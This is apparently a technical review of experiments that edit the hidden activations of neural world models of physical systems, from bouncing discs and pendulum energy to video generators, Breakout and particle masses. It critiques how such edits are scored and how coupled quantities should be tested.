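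The hidden responses were far from additive. Liu and Chen divided the mismatch between the actual response and the sum by the average length of the two, so 0 means perfect agreement and 2 means opposite directions. The median was 0.62 in the copies trained on single-component kicks and 0.50 in those trained on both kinds. Before measuring, Liu and Chen rescaled the hidden state to make every direction vary equally, so a mismatch in a direction that hardly affects the prediction counts as much as one in a direction that affects it strongly.

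Closeness in activation space can mislead in other ways too. In the copies trained on both kinds of kick, the predictions were better even though Liu and Chen's edits were further from the best four-direction approximation of the native counterfactual. In Vakalis's running-robot network, the predicted change in the hidden features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part that determined the speed reading was almost at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been. An experimenter who judged an edit by its distance from the native counterfactual could therefore accept one that gets the edited quantity wrong.

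### What training on kicks contributes

To find out how much the training kicks mattered, Liu and Chen trained three more copies on ordinary motion alone, with the same architecture and amount of training. They gave all three groups two-component kicks through the input:

| Training data | Cases passed | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion | 88.1% | 0.179 |
| Plus single-component kicks | 95.7% | 0.130 |
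| Plus single- and two-component kicks | 96.1% | 0.050 |

A network that had never trained on kicks could predict the consequences of most of them. This is less surprising than it would be for a video model, because the network receives the new velocity as input and collisions can also change a disc's velocity between observations. Training on kicks mainly made the predictions more accurate.

Liu and Chen didn't try the four-direction edit on the copies trained on ordinary motion, so it is unknown whether such a small edit works without special training data. This is the most important limit on their result, because most networks researchers want to edit learned from ordinary recordings. The world is also very simple, with numeric inputs, two discs, no randomness and no actions.

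### The failed position edits

Position is also a primitive coordinate, and a disc can be in any free part of the arena. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, kept all velocities the same, and used the simulator to calculate the new future. At every size, the edited predictions passed the basic test on all three development copies, but so did predictions with no edit and with a random edit of equal length.

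The decisive comparison was with an edit of the wrong disc. The paper's abstract and discussion say that the position edits failed these controls. The paper also reports that the specificity criteria "fail in 0/3 checkpoints", which would mean that every checkpoint met them, so the zero must be the number of checkpoints that passed.

The tolerances probably explain why making no edit was good enough. In the velocity experiment, the limit on the error in the edited quantity corresponds to a position error of between 0.22 and 0.27 for cases without a collision. If Liu and Chen used the same limits here, even the largest position shift was within them. Position shifts are also harder to detect because, without a collision, they don't grow over time. A shift of 0.20 is still 0.20 after 12 steps, while a velocity change of 0.264 has moved the disc by 0.79.

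The failure therefore provides very little evidence about how the network uses position. Predicting where the discs will be and whether they will collide requires their positions, so the network's accurate unedited predictions show that it has this information. Position may still be editable, since a good edit and a useless one would have received the same basic score. A more sensitive test could use head-on collisions. Moving one disc sideways by 0.20 before such a collision tilts the line between the centres at contact by about 24 degrees, which clearly changes the directions in which both discs leave. The experimenter would also have to check that the network can predict the result when the shifted position is given as input, because its training data contain velocity jumps but no position jumps.

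A small experiment on another network had more success editing position, though it was judged by a weaker standard. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli edited a LeWorldModel trained on a task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. Steering moved the arm's position reading by 60 to 340 pixels while changing other readings much less. No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as far. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it, and suggests retraining on scenes that place the two independently. Without that retraining, the explanation is a reasonable guess. The readings were also taken only from the edited frame, so even the arm result doesn't show that the network would predict the right motion afterwards.

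### Where the edit goes after one step

A successful edit may not keep acting along the four directions in which the experimenter wrote it. In the spring example, if a blow adds 0.2 to the momentum, then a quarter of a cycle later the edited and unedited springs have the same momentum, but their positions differ by 0.2. Someone who looked only at momentum would wrongly conclude that the edit had vanished.

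Chen and Liu used a similar approach to follow the velocity edit through the disc network. After each step, they subtracted the unedited hidden state from the edited one and measured the share of the difference's squared length that still lay in the original four directions. Across trained copies, the median share ranged from 0.8 to 13.7 percent after one step and from 1.4 to 10.6 percent after twelve. A random direction would have a share of about 2 percent, since the hidden state has 192 dimensions.

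This rapid departure is unsurprising given the network's layout. The edit enters through the 16 numbers per disc that the network recomputes at every step, so its effect lasts only if it passes into the other numbers. The layout also explains why Liu and Chen could reuse the map from step 7 at other times. In each of those tests, the edit followed a new observation, which enters through the same 16 numbers.

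Chen and Liu then asked whether the network's own dynamics could predict where the difference would go. Let δ₀ be the edit, and let Jᵢ be the matrix that lists how each hidden number after step i + 1 depends on each hidden number after step i, calculated along the unedited run. For a small edit, the difference after k steps is

$$\hat{\delta}_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

Applying the same matrices to the four original directions gives a new set of directions for each step of each run. These contained 86.9 to 97.4 percent of the actual difference after one step and 87.8 to 98.3 percent after twelve. By construction, they would contain all of the difference if the edit were extremely small. The percentages show that edits of realistic size still follow the approximation fairly closely in direction.

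### Restarting from the predicted difference

Agreement in direction doesn't guarantee the right future, so Chen and Liu tested the predicted difference directly. They took the unedited run after k steps, added the predicted difference to its hidden state, and let the network continue. They measured each run's error against the future of the native counterfactual and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{e_{\text{unedited}} - e_{\text{restart}}}{e_{\text{unedited}} - e_{\text{edited}}}$$

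A recovery of 0 means the restart did no better than the unedited run, and 1 means it did as well as the original edit. For example, if the errors were 0.40 for the unedited run, 0.13 for the restart and 0.10 for the edited run, the recovery would be 0.9. In nine further copies of the network, each scored separately with and without collisions, the median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034, and 17 of the 18 values were above 0.85.

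The ratio can be high even when the original edit achieved little. The highest recovery, 1.034, came from a copy in which the original edit improved on the unedited run in too few cases for a fair comparison. Chen and Liu therefore also required the restart to beat three alternatives of equal length: the edit with its sign reversed, the edit for the wrong disc, and a different combination of the same four directions. Seven of the nine copies passed this test, or seven of ten counting the copy they had excluded beforehand.

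Chen and Liu also tested how the network would respond to further changes. They found the directions in the hidden state to which the next eight predictions were most sensitive, and compared them with the same directions in the native counterfactual. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of directions are identical, the edit increased the overlap by 0.08 to 0.10 in two copies of the network, but by less than 0.01 in a third. At least in the first two, the edit made the network's sensitivities more like those it has when it observes the kick.

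An LSTM with almost the same number of weights gave similar results, although an observation can affect its whole state at once. The edit needed six directions in the LSTM's 384-number state. Edits with one, two and four directions had failed on all three development copies. In three new copies, the six directions carried forward contained 93.6 to 99.7 percent of the difference, and recovery was between 0.894 and 0.986. Chen and Liu obtained the starting edit by projecting the real native counterfactual onto the six directions. They did not use a map from the request, so the LSTM result supports their account of how an edit is carried forward but doesn't show that an experimenter could calculate the edit from a request.

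### Small edits and full-sized edits

The restart uses a linear approximation to carry the difference forward, then runs the real network for the remaining steps. Chen and Liu also tried replacing the network with one linear map from the hidden state to the next eight predictions. They tested the map on small changes by pushing the hidden state along 52 directions, each time by a tenth of the edit's length. The predicted and actual rankings of the effects had a correlation above 0.999. The ranking was easier because they had chosen some directions for their large effects and others for having almost none.

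At full size the same approach became inaccurate, especially when the discs collided. In the three copies tested, the median errors were 42, 25 and 19 percent of the actual change without a collision, and 116, 85 and 62 percent with one. An error above 100 percent is worse than predicting that the edit changes nothing. Collisions are hard for a linear map because a slightly different velocity can turn a direct hit into a glancing one or a miss. Chen and Liu also recalculated the map at 33 points between the unedited and edited hidden states and added up the small changes. The total matched the real change to within a few millionths, which confirms that the large errors arise because the map changes between the two states.

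## Energy edits that leave the prediction unchanged

An experimenter can change a disc's velocity alone, so each velocity edit had one correct outcome. An energy edit has no single correct outcome until the experimenter chooses a target state. Liao and Cao didn't choose one. To test whether the networks use energy, they copied only the energy component of the activations from another run and checked whether the prediction changed to match that run's energy. It didn't, and they concluded that the networks encode energy but don't use it to predict the next state. This is probably true of the small networks they trained, but the edits are weak evidence for it.

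### The swap and its score

Their main example is the pendulum network, which takes the angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts both one step later. The pendulum's energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, where g is the strength of gravity. After swapping in the donor's value along the energy probe's direction, Liao and Cao let the network complete a single step. They avoid longer rollouts, in which accumulated errors would mix with the effect of the edit. Let Δg be the resulting change in one number taken from the output, and let Δφ be the donor's energy minus the original energy. The score is the correlation between the two over many pairs of states:

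$$\tau = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta g, \Delta\phi)$$

τ is 1 if the output rises in proportion to the donor's energy and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Two controls guard against false positives by repeating the swap, one along a direction fitted to shuffled energy labels and the other along a random direction. Both must give a τ near 0.

Liao and Cao calculate τ for two outputs. One is a single coordinate of the predicted next state. The other comes from a new readout, a small network that they train on the activations of the original network, whose weights stay frozen. For the pendulum, the readout predicts the largest angle the swing reaches (the turning point), which depends only on the energy.

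For the pendulum's next state τ was −0.01, and for the turning point it was +0.97. Other systems gave a similar contrast:

| System | Quantity | R² of probe | τ, next state | τ, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Oscillating electric circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
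| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave on a line | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Orbiting body | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Another group trained Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million weights. Liao and Cao edited it at its bottleneck, the deepest and most compressed layer, using 512 flows from a fluid-dynamics dataset.

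Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The 0.99 for the wave comes from a network trained to output energy. In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, a probe could read energy with an R² of only 0.13, so swapping energy in that network gives little evidence about edits to a quantity that the network encodes well. The pendulum's +0.97 fell to +0.17 when Liao and Cao calculated confidence intervals with a more conservative estimator.

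### Linear momentum and the mirror-image problem

For total momentum, by contrast, τ for the next state was −0.71 for the wave and −1.02 for two masses joined by a spring. The second figure is an error, because a correlation can't be below −1, and the paper's appendix also gives −0.69 for the same case. Liao and Cao set both cases aside as confounded. They argue that total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network outputs, so swapping it automatically changes the output. Energy depends on the squares of the velocities and has almost no linear relation with the outputs across the data. They allow for a negative correlation but don't derive it. The sign may be negative because a swap along a probe's weights also disturbs other variables, so that one velocity falls while total momentum rises.

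To test the explanation, Liao and Cao trained a readout to output asinh(P), which rises with the total momentum P but flattens at large values, and got τ = +0.60. They conclude that the algebraic relation between a quantity and the output decides whether a swap has an effect. But the comparison changed more than the algebra, because the first output was a velocity at the next step and the second was a function of the total momentum. Their main table also lists τ = +1.00 for momentum with a readout trained on the conserved quantity, so the flattening wasn't needed to make τ positive.

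A simpler explanation fits both the momentum and energy results, and it reveals a serious problem with the score, which can be 0 even when an edit works perfectly. Suppose an ideal edit raises the spring's energy from 1 to 2 by increasing the size of its momentum. If the spring starts at x = 1 and p = 1, its predicted position a tenth of a time unit later should rise from 1.09 to 1.17. If it starts at x = −1 and p = −1, which has the same energy, the prediction should fall from −1.09 to −1.17. The energy rises by 1 in both cases, but the outputs change by 0.07 in opposite directions, so the correlation is 0 if the data contain both states equally often. Copying the donor's whole state would also give 0.

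The pendulum, the circuit, the wave and the orbits all have such mirror images (for the orbits, the state is rotated half a turn around the centre), so most of the zeros in the table would appear whether or not the networks used energy. Momentum's effects don't cancel, because momentum changes sign in the mirror image. The readout's changes don't cancel either, because the turning point is the same for both states.

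Liao and Cao describe the prediction as essentially unchanged. They also report the slope of Δg against Δφ, but the slope misses the same changes as the score. The average distance between edited and unedited predictions would show whether the output had moved. The two controls can't reveal the problem, because their correct result is also 0. The experiment needs a swap that should change the next state in a way the score can detect.

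One of their checks suggests that the score may miss large changes in the prediction. For the pendulum, they also swapped subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions and again found slopes no larger than random ones, which they offer as evidence that a single direction hadn't been too narrow. But a pendulum's state is only two numbers, so swapping 16 dimensions probably carried over much of the donor's angle and velocity, which should have changed the prediction a great deal.

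Mirror images can't explain one of the zeros. In Poseidon-B, Liao and Cao also swapped the total flow in one direction, which reverses in the mirror image. A probe could read this flow almost perfectly at the bottleneck, but swapping it there gave a τ of only +0.06, compared with +0.36 at a layer near the output. Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design in which side connections carry information from early layers to late ones around the bottleneck, so the original flow could still reach the output.

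### Intact copies of the state

If a better measure did show no change in the pendulum's predicted next state, the network might not use energy. Or it might use energy in normal runs but rely, in the edited run, on copies of the angle and velocity that the swap left intact. In that case, the edited activations contain an energy that contradicts the rest of the state, as in the spring example with x = 1, p = 1 and E = 2.

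Liao and Cao acknowledge that networks store energy redundantly. They found that the rest of the network reversed between 76 and 99.9 percent of a swap's effect within one step, and they argue from this that their values of τ are lower bounds. The true dependence could then be stronger than the score, which helps their positive results but weakens the negative ones, because a score near zero is compatible with heavy use. Network width also affects τ. When they trained a pendulum readout on energy, τ peaked at +0.70 with 16 hidden numbers and fell to +0.19 with 64, although the probe was equally accurate at both sizes. Since that readout has to depend on energy, a test that gives it a score of only +0.19 can easily miss a weaker dependence.

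The other argument, which doesn't depend on the swap, is that angle and velocity already determine the next state, so energy adds nothing. This is correct, so a network that receives both as input and only has to advance them by a short step probably doesn't use energy. But the argument shows only that a network can do without energy. The spring's next position also follows from its position, energy and direction of motion, so a network could equally do without momentum.

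Two observations support Liao and Cao's conclusion better than the swaps do, because neither requires a contradictory state. In the first, Liao and Cao forced one pendulum network to pass everything through a layer of only two numbers. That layer still had to carry the state, but its R² for energy was about 0.003, so neither number was simply the energy. The second is the low R² of 0.13 in the wave network. Both suggest that training networks to predict the next state does little to make them build an energy variable.

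Some other networks contain unused copies of decodable information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image transformers that count objects. In their last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing the activations at these positions changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

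A language model gave a different result for energy. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-14B read the positions of three masses joined by springs and predict where the third would go. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability to estimate how much that activation contributed. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more strongly with energy tended to contribute more, most clearly in the middle layers. Correlation with position showed no such pattern.

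This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't test energy edits. Song and colleagues chose gradients partly because it is unclear how to build a steering direction for a physical quantity. A gradient estimates the effect of changing one activation while the others at that layer stay fixed, so it involves the same contradiction on a very small scale. Total energy is also constant within each run, so an activation that tracks it may instead be tracking another fixed property, such as spring stiffness. However, kinetic and potential energy, which vary within a run, showed a similar pattern.

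### What a separately trained readout shows

Liao and Cao's title says that the objective decides whether a network uses energy, but in the pendulum test the new objective trained only the readout. The original network stayed frozen, and its training had never required it to output a turning point. The τ of +0.97 shows that the network's activations contain energy in a form the readout can use, and that the swap changed the value the readout received. This is a good check that the edit had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the original network's later layers use the same information.

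In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) measure what a network has encoded by applying linear readouts to its frozen activations. They keep the readouts linear so that the readouts can't learn the physics themselves. In a simulated layer of turbulent gas, a linear readout recovered internal energy as about 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. They warn that retraining the network along with the readout can produce good physics even where the original network had failed. In a simulated supernova, full retraining brought the error in the energy down to about 18 percent, even though the original network had predicted the explosion poorly. Freezing the network avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the network uses what it has encoded.

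Training the whole network on the new task would be more informative. If a network is trained to output the turning point and a swap changes its output, the swap has affected a computation that the network itself learned. That result still wouldn't be evidence about a different network that predicts the next state.

Liao and Cao show that comparing the two values of τ can be useful. They tested twelve networks trained on a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe recovered the relevant quantity from every network with an R² of 1.00. The difference between the two values was about −0.13 in the networks that relied on the shortcut and +0.66 in the others. On new data where the shortcut failed, the first group was right 14 percent of the time and the second group 100 percent. The difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, but with twelve networks in two distinct groups, any measure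 that separates the groups will correlate highly with accuracy.

### The dilemma of derived quantities

A better energy edit would remove the contradiction by also changing the momentum. With x = 1, p = 1.732 and E = 2, the spring's predicted position should be 1.17. But a network that ignores energy and calculates from position and momentum would also predict 1.17, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the network uses energy. Changing energy alone is also inconclusive if the prediction stays the same, because the edited state is inconsistent.

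This dilemma affects standard checks of edit quality. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score edits with a separate set of probes that were not used to make them. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the intended property, and selectivity measures how little it changed the others. They tested a language model that chooses between singular and plural verbs, where the number of the subject and the number of a nearby noun can vary separately. An energy edit scores perfectly on both measures only if the probes read a new energy with the old position and momentum, which is an impossible state. The separate probes are still useful for finding copies of the old energy that an edit missed. But Canby and colleagues trained their probes on data in which the two properties were independent, and energy cannot be independent of the whole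 state in any dataset.

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Nobody can change a person's mental state while holding every detail of the brain fixed, and some conclude that mental states have no effects of their own. Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. On that view, an experimenter shouldn't require energy to change while position and momentum stay fixed.

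Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, instead counts a higher-level quantity as a cause only if setting it to a given value has the same effect, or nearly the same, however that value is reached. The spring's energy meets this condition for the width of the swing, but not for the next position, which depends on which target state is used to set the energy. Total cholesterol also failed to meet it in early diet trials. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some trials found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found that it increased the disease.

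So energy alone doesn't cause the spring's next position. A network could still calculate energy as an intermediate step and combine it with position and direction. We would have to examine its activations to find out whether it does.

### Comparisons that separate energy from the state

It is useful to compare an edit that keeps the energy constant with one that changes it. Woodward describes the general idea in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, which is to fix the higher-level value, vary the details beneath it, and check that the effect stays the same. From x = 1 and p = 1, moving the spring to x = 0.51 and p = 1.32 keeps the energy at 1, while moving it to x = p = 1.414 raises the energy to 2. Both moves have the same length on a plot of x against p. An output that depends only on energy, such as the width of the swing, should change only after the second move.

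Every accurate network will pass that test, however it calculates the width, so passing doesn't show whether the network represents energy as a separate variable. The comparison is more useful for checking the supposed energy direction. Swapping the component along that direction between two runs with equal energy should leave the prediction unchanged, even if their positions and momenta differ. If the prediction changes, the component carries something besides energy.

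Deliberate contradictions can reveal more, if the experimenter makes them in both directions. Suppose that a layer holds only x, p and E, and that later layers calculate the next position either from x and p or from x, E and the direction of motion:

| Values after the edit | Predicted from x and p | Predicted from x, E and direction |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, p = 1, E = 1 (no edit) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
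| x = 1, p = 1, E = 2 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| x = 1, p = 1.732, E = 1 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| x = 1, p = 1.732, E = 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The two calculations give the same prediction after the consistent edit in the last row, but different predictions after the contradictory edits. The third row also addresses redundant copies of the energy, because changing only the momentum leaves every stored copy at its old value. A prediction of 1.17 then shows that the network didn't need any of them. The network could still calculate the energy afresh from the new momentum in a later layer, so the result applies only to energy stored at the edited layer.

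A prediction of 1.09 in the third row would be harder to interpret, because intact copies of the momentum could also cause it. A result that matches neither column may only mean that the contradiction disrupted the network. Editing momentum without changing energy is difficult, and the experimenter would have to check both with separate probes. They should also compare each prediction with the calculated value for that state, since a correlation over all states would hide the mirror-image changes.

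### Editing the rule of motion in a spring network

In 2024, before these energy swaps, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had edited tied quantities without creating a contradiction. They trained 25 small transformers on the positions and velocities of springs, each with its own frequency ω₀ and time step Δt. They didn't edit energy or the spring's state. Instead they looked for the coefficients that turn one state into the next. The exact rule is a matrix, called a matrix exponential:

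$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{next}} \\ v_{\text{next}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega_0\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega_0}\sin \omega_0\Delta t \\ -\omega_0 \sin \omega_0\Delta t & \cos \omega_0\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

With ω₀ = 1 and Δt = 0.1, this moves the spring from x = 1 and v = 1 to x = 1.09. The networks might instead have used one of two approximate methods. One combines several earlier states, and the other adds up successive powers of the time step. Each method has its own coefficients.

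For each method, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear map from the coefficients to the network's hidden state, the reverse of a normal probe. They then replaced the real hidden state with the map's output and ran the rest of the network. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average, and the errors were about a tenth of those with the other methods.

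Next they changed Δt or ω₀, recalculated all the coefficients, and generated a new hidden state from them. If Δt doubles to 0.2 in the example, the predicted position should become 1.18. In the networks they tested, predictions followed the changed values best when they used the matrix exponential. The four entries of the matrix depend on each other, so a matrix with only one entry changed would generally describe a spring whose swings grow or shrink at every step. Recalculating all four from Δt and ω₀ kept them consistent.

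The coefficients of all three methods depend on the same Δt and ω₀, so it was still unclear which method the networks used. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and fitted the other methods' coefficients to them. The fits were about as good as in the real networks, so the traces of the other methods could be by-products of the matrix exponential, although a network could still combine methods. The evidence was much weaker for springs that lose energy to friction. The three sets of coefficients together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states for these springs, and the networks may have used a method that Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't considered.

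## Edits of motion and mass in video, game and particle-physics models

Kantamneni and colleagues could recalculate every coefficient of their spring networks because they knew the exact rule of motion. Networks that encode video or generate particle collisions have no short rule to edit. Researchers edit these networks too, and usually check whether the edited quantity changed. When variables are coupled, the effect on the unedited quantities matters just as much, and published experiments differ widely in how much they show about this effect.

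### Turning a ball in a video encoder

Joseph and colleagues edited the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2, a network that turns short videos into activations. Each video shows one ball rolling in a straight line without friction, in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. Direction and speed can vary separately, so an edit can in principle change the ball's direction without changing its speed.

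The neurons that respond to direction form a ring, but editing only the two dimensions of that ring hardly changed the direction a probe read. To find the rest of the information about direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the angle, removed the dimensions it used, and fitted another probe to what was left. At layer 8 they could repeat this 25 times before the probes stopped working. They then changed the activation only along these dimensions, so that the probes would read the target angle.

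Joseph and colleagues steered all their test videos towards 90 degrees and measured the result with a separate probe not used in the edit. Before the edit, its readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Steering with one to five of the original probes left an error above 50 degrees, while steering with 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9 degrees. They also report an error below 0.5 degrees when they used every probe direction, but the separate probe is the better test because the edit is designed to satisfy the steering probes.

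They don't report the ball's speed or position after the edit. The direction of motion is the direction of the line through the ball's successive positions, so if the activations still place the ball along its old path, the new direction is inconsistent with those positions. The experiment also ends with a probe reading, without running the second part of V-JEPA 2, which predicts hidden or future stretches of a video. Running it on the edited activations would show whether the ball's later positions follow the new direction.

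The need for dozens of dimensions may also depend on the probe. A probe that draws on many copies of the same information will keep returning the old angle until most of the copies have changed, regardless of which copies the rest of the network uses. In the LeWorldModel experiment by orikabeli, successive probes could read a robot arm's position from about 21 separate directions, yet pushing along one direction was enough to change the reading.

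*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, another 2026 analysis of the same encoder, found that direction of motion occupies 57 percent of the dimensions. Removing that part of the activations at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions in activation space. A part that large probably also contains much of the information about speed and position, so the large effect doesn't show that the removal affected only direction of motion.

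### Reversing a ball in generated video

Kneifl and colleagues went further by examining the generated video. Their three generators start from random noise and remove it in 40 steps. Without an edit, all 52 of their starting noises produced a ball rolling left. During the first 10 steps, they rotated the activations at one layer about a quarter of the way towards a probe direction for "rolling right". They used a separate vector for each position in the video because the ball fills only a small part of the picture.

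A program then tracked the ball and classified its motion. For comparison, Kneifl and colleagues asked for a ball rolling right in the text prompt, and also reversed the push so that it pointed towards the motion the ball already had:

| Generator | Push right: ball rolls right | Prompt says right: ball rolls right | Push left: ball rolls right | Push left: ball still rolls left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
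| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The first three columns of results are good evidence that the direction of the push matters. The last column shows the push's side effects. A leftward push on a ball that already rolls left should leave it rolling left, but in Open-Sora only a third of the balls still did. None rolled right, so the other two thirds had no clear horizontal motion. The tracker uses that category for balls that move vertically or ambiguously, and for videos in which the picture degenerates or new objects appear. Pushes of this size therefore often damage the motion, even when the ball already rolls in the intended direction.

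Nobody measured whether the reversed balls moved in a physically realistic way. To count as rolling right, a ball had to stay visible to the tracker for at least 30 percent of the clip and keep moving in mostly the same direction. It could still have changed speed or size, or slid instead of rolling. The unedited videos are also a poor standard for realistic motion, because the prompt describes a ball at rest that starts to roll and speeds up across the floor with nothing pushing it.

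This edit does avoid one conflict, because it comes so early in the process that most of the video is still undetermined and the ball's whole path can form around the new direction. The result corresponds to a ball that rolled in that direction from the start, whereas Liu and Chen's disc edits represent a kick partway through a motion that the network has already processed.

Kneifl and colleagues could not produce similar edits for other quantities. Their good probes for quantities such as speed and gravity used activations averaged over many positions, which give one vector for the whole video. When they used such vectors to edit rolling direction, weak edits had no effect, and strong ones smeared the video or made the whole picture drift before the ball changed course.

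Editing mass would have a further problem in their videos. They gave every ball the same density, because otherwise nobody could tell a ball's mass by looking at it. A ball with twice the radius therefore always has eight times the mass, and the videos never show a small heavy ball, though physics allows one. A direction fitted to these videos as "mass" could equally be a direction for size, and pushing along it might make the ball grow.

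### What a correlation of 0.97 measures

Zhang edited the ball and paddle in IRIS, a network that simulates the Atari game Breakout, and reports correlations above 0.95 between the size of the edit and the size of the change in the network's next prediction. IRIS divides each frame into 16 patches, gives each one a code, and predicts the codes one at a time. Zhang measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

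Almost any direction could pass this test. For small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push, provided the direction affects the prediction at all. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between a number α and its square is

$$\mathrm{corr}(\alpha, \alpha^2) = \sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$$

Zhang reports correlations of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and the paddle's position. Without the same measurement for random directions, these correlations show little more than that the network responds smoothly.

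Even the largest push to the ball changed the prediction very little, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. The largest push to the paddle gave about 0.033, while replacing the most important of the 16 codes in a frame gave more than 1. Zhang suggests that the network relies more on the paddle, but pushes of equal length in the activations need not correspond to equal distances on the screen.

Zhang didn't check where the ball ended up. The test stops at the next code, so it also doesn't show whether the paddle stayed in place or whether the ball bounced correctly in later frames. Breakout would be useful for checking this because its variables depend on each other in different ways. The rules link the score to the bricks destroyed, so a higher score with an untouched wall is impossible. Only the player's habits link the ball and paddle. A competent player keeps the paddle near the ball, but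 an edit that separates them still produces a possible state, in which the player is about to miss.

### The arm that moved and the block that did not

A similar link in the training data may explain the best-known failure with LeWorldModel. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced this network in *LeWorldModel*. They train it to predict the next encoding. Their training also pushes the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution, spread equally in every direction, so that the network can't give every frame the same encoding.

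orikabeli's experiment is informal, but it asks the right question about unedited quantities. For ten frames with the arm and the T-shaped block near the centre, orikabeli measured how far each edit moved the intended reading and how far it moved the others. In one test, some of the activations came from a donor frame in which the arm was further left. At first the block's angle changed so much that the method seemed useless. With donors whose block had the same angle as in the original frame, the edit reached a selectivity of 5.49, meaning that the intended reading moved about five and a half times as much as the others. No law links the arm's position to the block's angle, so the earlier failure came from the choice of donors.

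orikabeli traced the failure to move the block alone to training data in which it moves only when the arm does. On this view, no edit can recover a separation that the encoder never had to learn.

This explanation combines a physical law with a fact about the data. The law is that a block at rest needs a push before it moves. That restricts sequences of frames, but in a single frame the block can be anywhere that doesn't overlap the arm. LeWorldModel's encoder processes one frame at a time, so it cannot detect that a block moved without a push. It can only learn how often each combination of positions occurs, which depends on how the recordings were made.

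The encoder also seems to separate the arm and the block better than the explanation implies. The readouts that orikabeli used to score the edits recovered each position from new frames with an R² of at least 0.984. A readout that predicted the block's position from the arm's could reach that R² only if the two positions had a correlation above 0.99, which is unlikely because the arm has to approach the block from different sides.

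The problem may therefore lie in the edits. If frames with the block on the left usually have the arm on the left too, the average difference between "block left" and "block right" frames includes a movement of the arm. LeWorldModel's training encourages activations to vary equally in every direction. When they do, Haufe's formula leaves a probe's weight vector unchanged, so the vector has the same problem. Steering along the block's probe would also move the arm, in proportion to the correlation between their positions. An experimenter could try removing the part of the block direction that changes the arm's reading, without retraining the model.

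### Separating laws from habits of the data

orikabeli suggests retraining on frames that place the arm and the block independently. Such frames could also test the existing encoder. An experimenter could show it two frames that differ only in the block's position and check whether the block's readout changes to match while the arm's stays the same. If so, the network can represent that combination of positions, and the difference between the two encodings is the edit that the other methods failed to find. If the readouts are wrong, the combination is probably too unfamiliar, and new training data might help.

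A simulator can generate frames with the block anywhere on the table, or with a small ball that is heavy. It can't generate frames in which a spring's energy changes while its position, momentum, stiffness and mass stay the same, because those quantities define the energy. More data would therefore weaken the dependences for the block and the ball, but not the one for the spring.

The standard for a good edit depends on the kind of link. When the link comes from the data, a change in the other variable is a side effect, so an edit that moves the block should not also move the arm. If a definition or a law creates the link, some other variable has to change, and an edit that changes nothing else has failed. A selectivity score like orikabeli's therefore suits the arm and the block but would penalise a correct edit of energy. Two experiments on quantities of the second kind, the mass of a particle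 and the swirl of a fluid, show what researchers can check instead.

### Moving the mass of the Z boson

The Z boson is a heavy particle that decays almost immediately, sometimes into a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Detectors record the muons, and physicists calculate the mass m of whatever produced them from the two energies and the angle θ between their paths:

$$m^2 \approx 2E_+E_-(1-\cos\theta)$$

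The mass of a muon pair is a derived quantity, like the energy of a spring. Particle physicists measure both mass and energy in GeV. In a plot of many pairs' masses, the pairs from Z bosons form a peak near 91.2 GeV. Two muons that fly off in opposite directions with 45.6 GeV each have this mass. An instruction to raise the mass to 103 GeV doesn't determine the muons' energies, which could be 51.5 GeV each, or 60 and 44.2 GeV.

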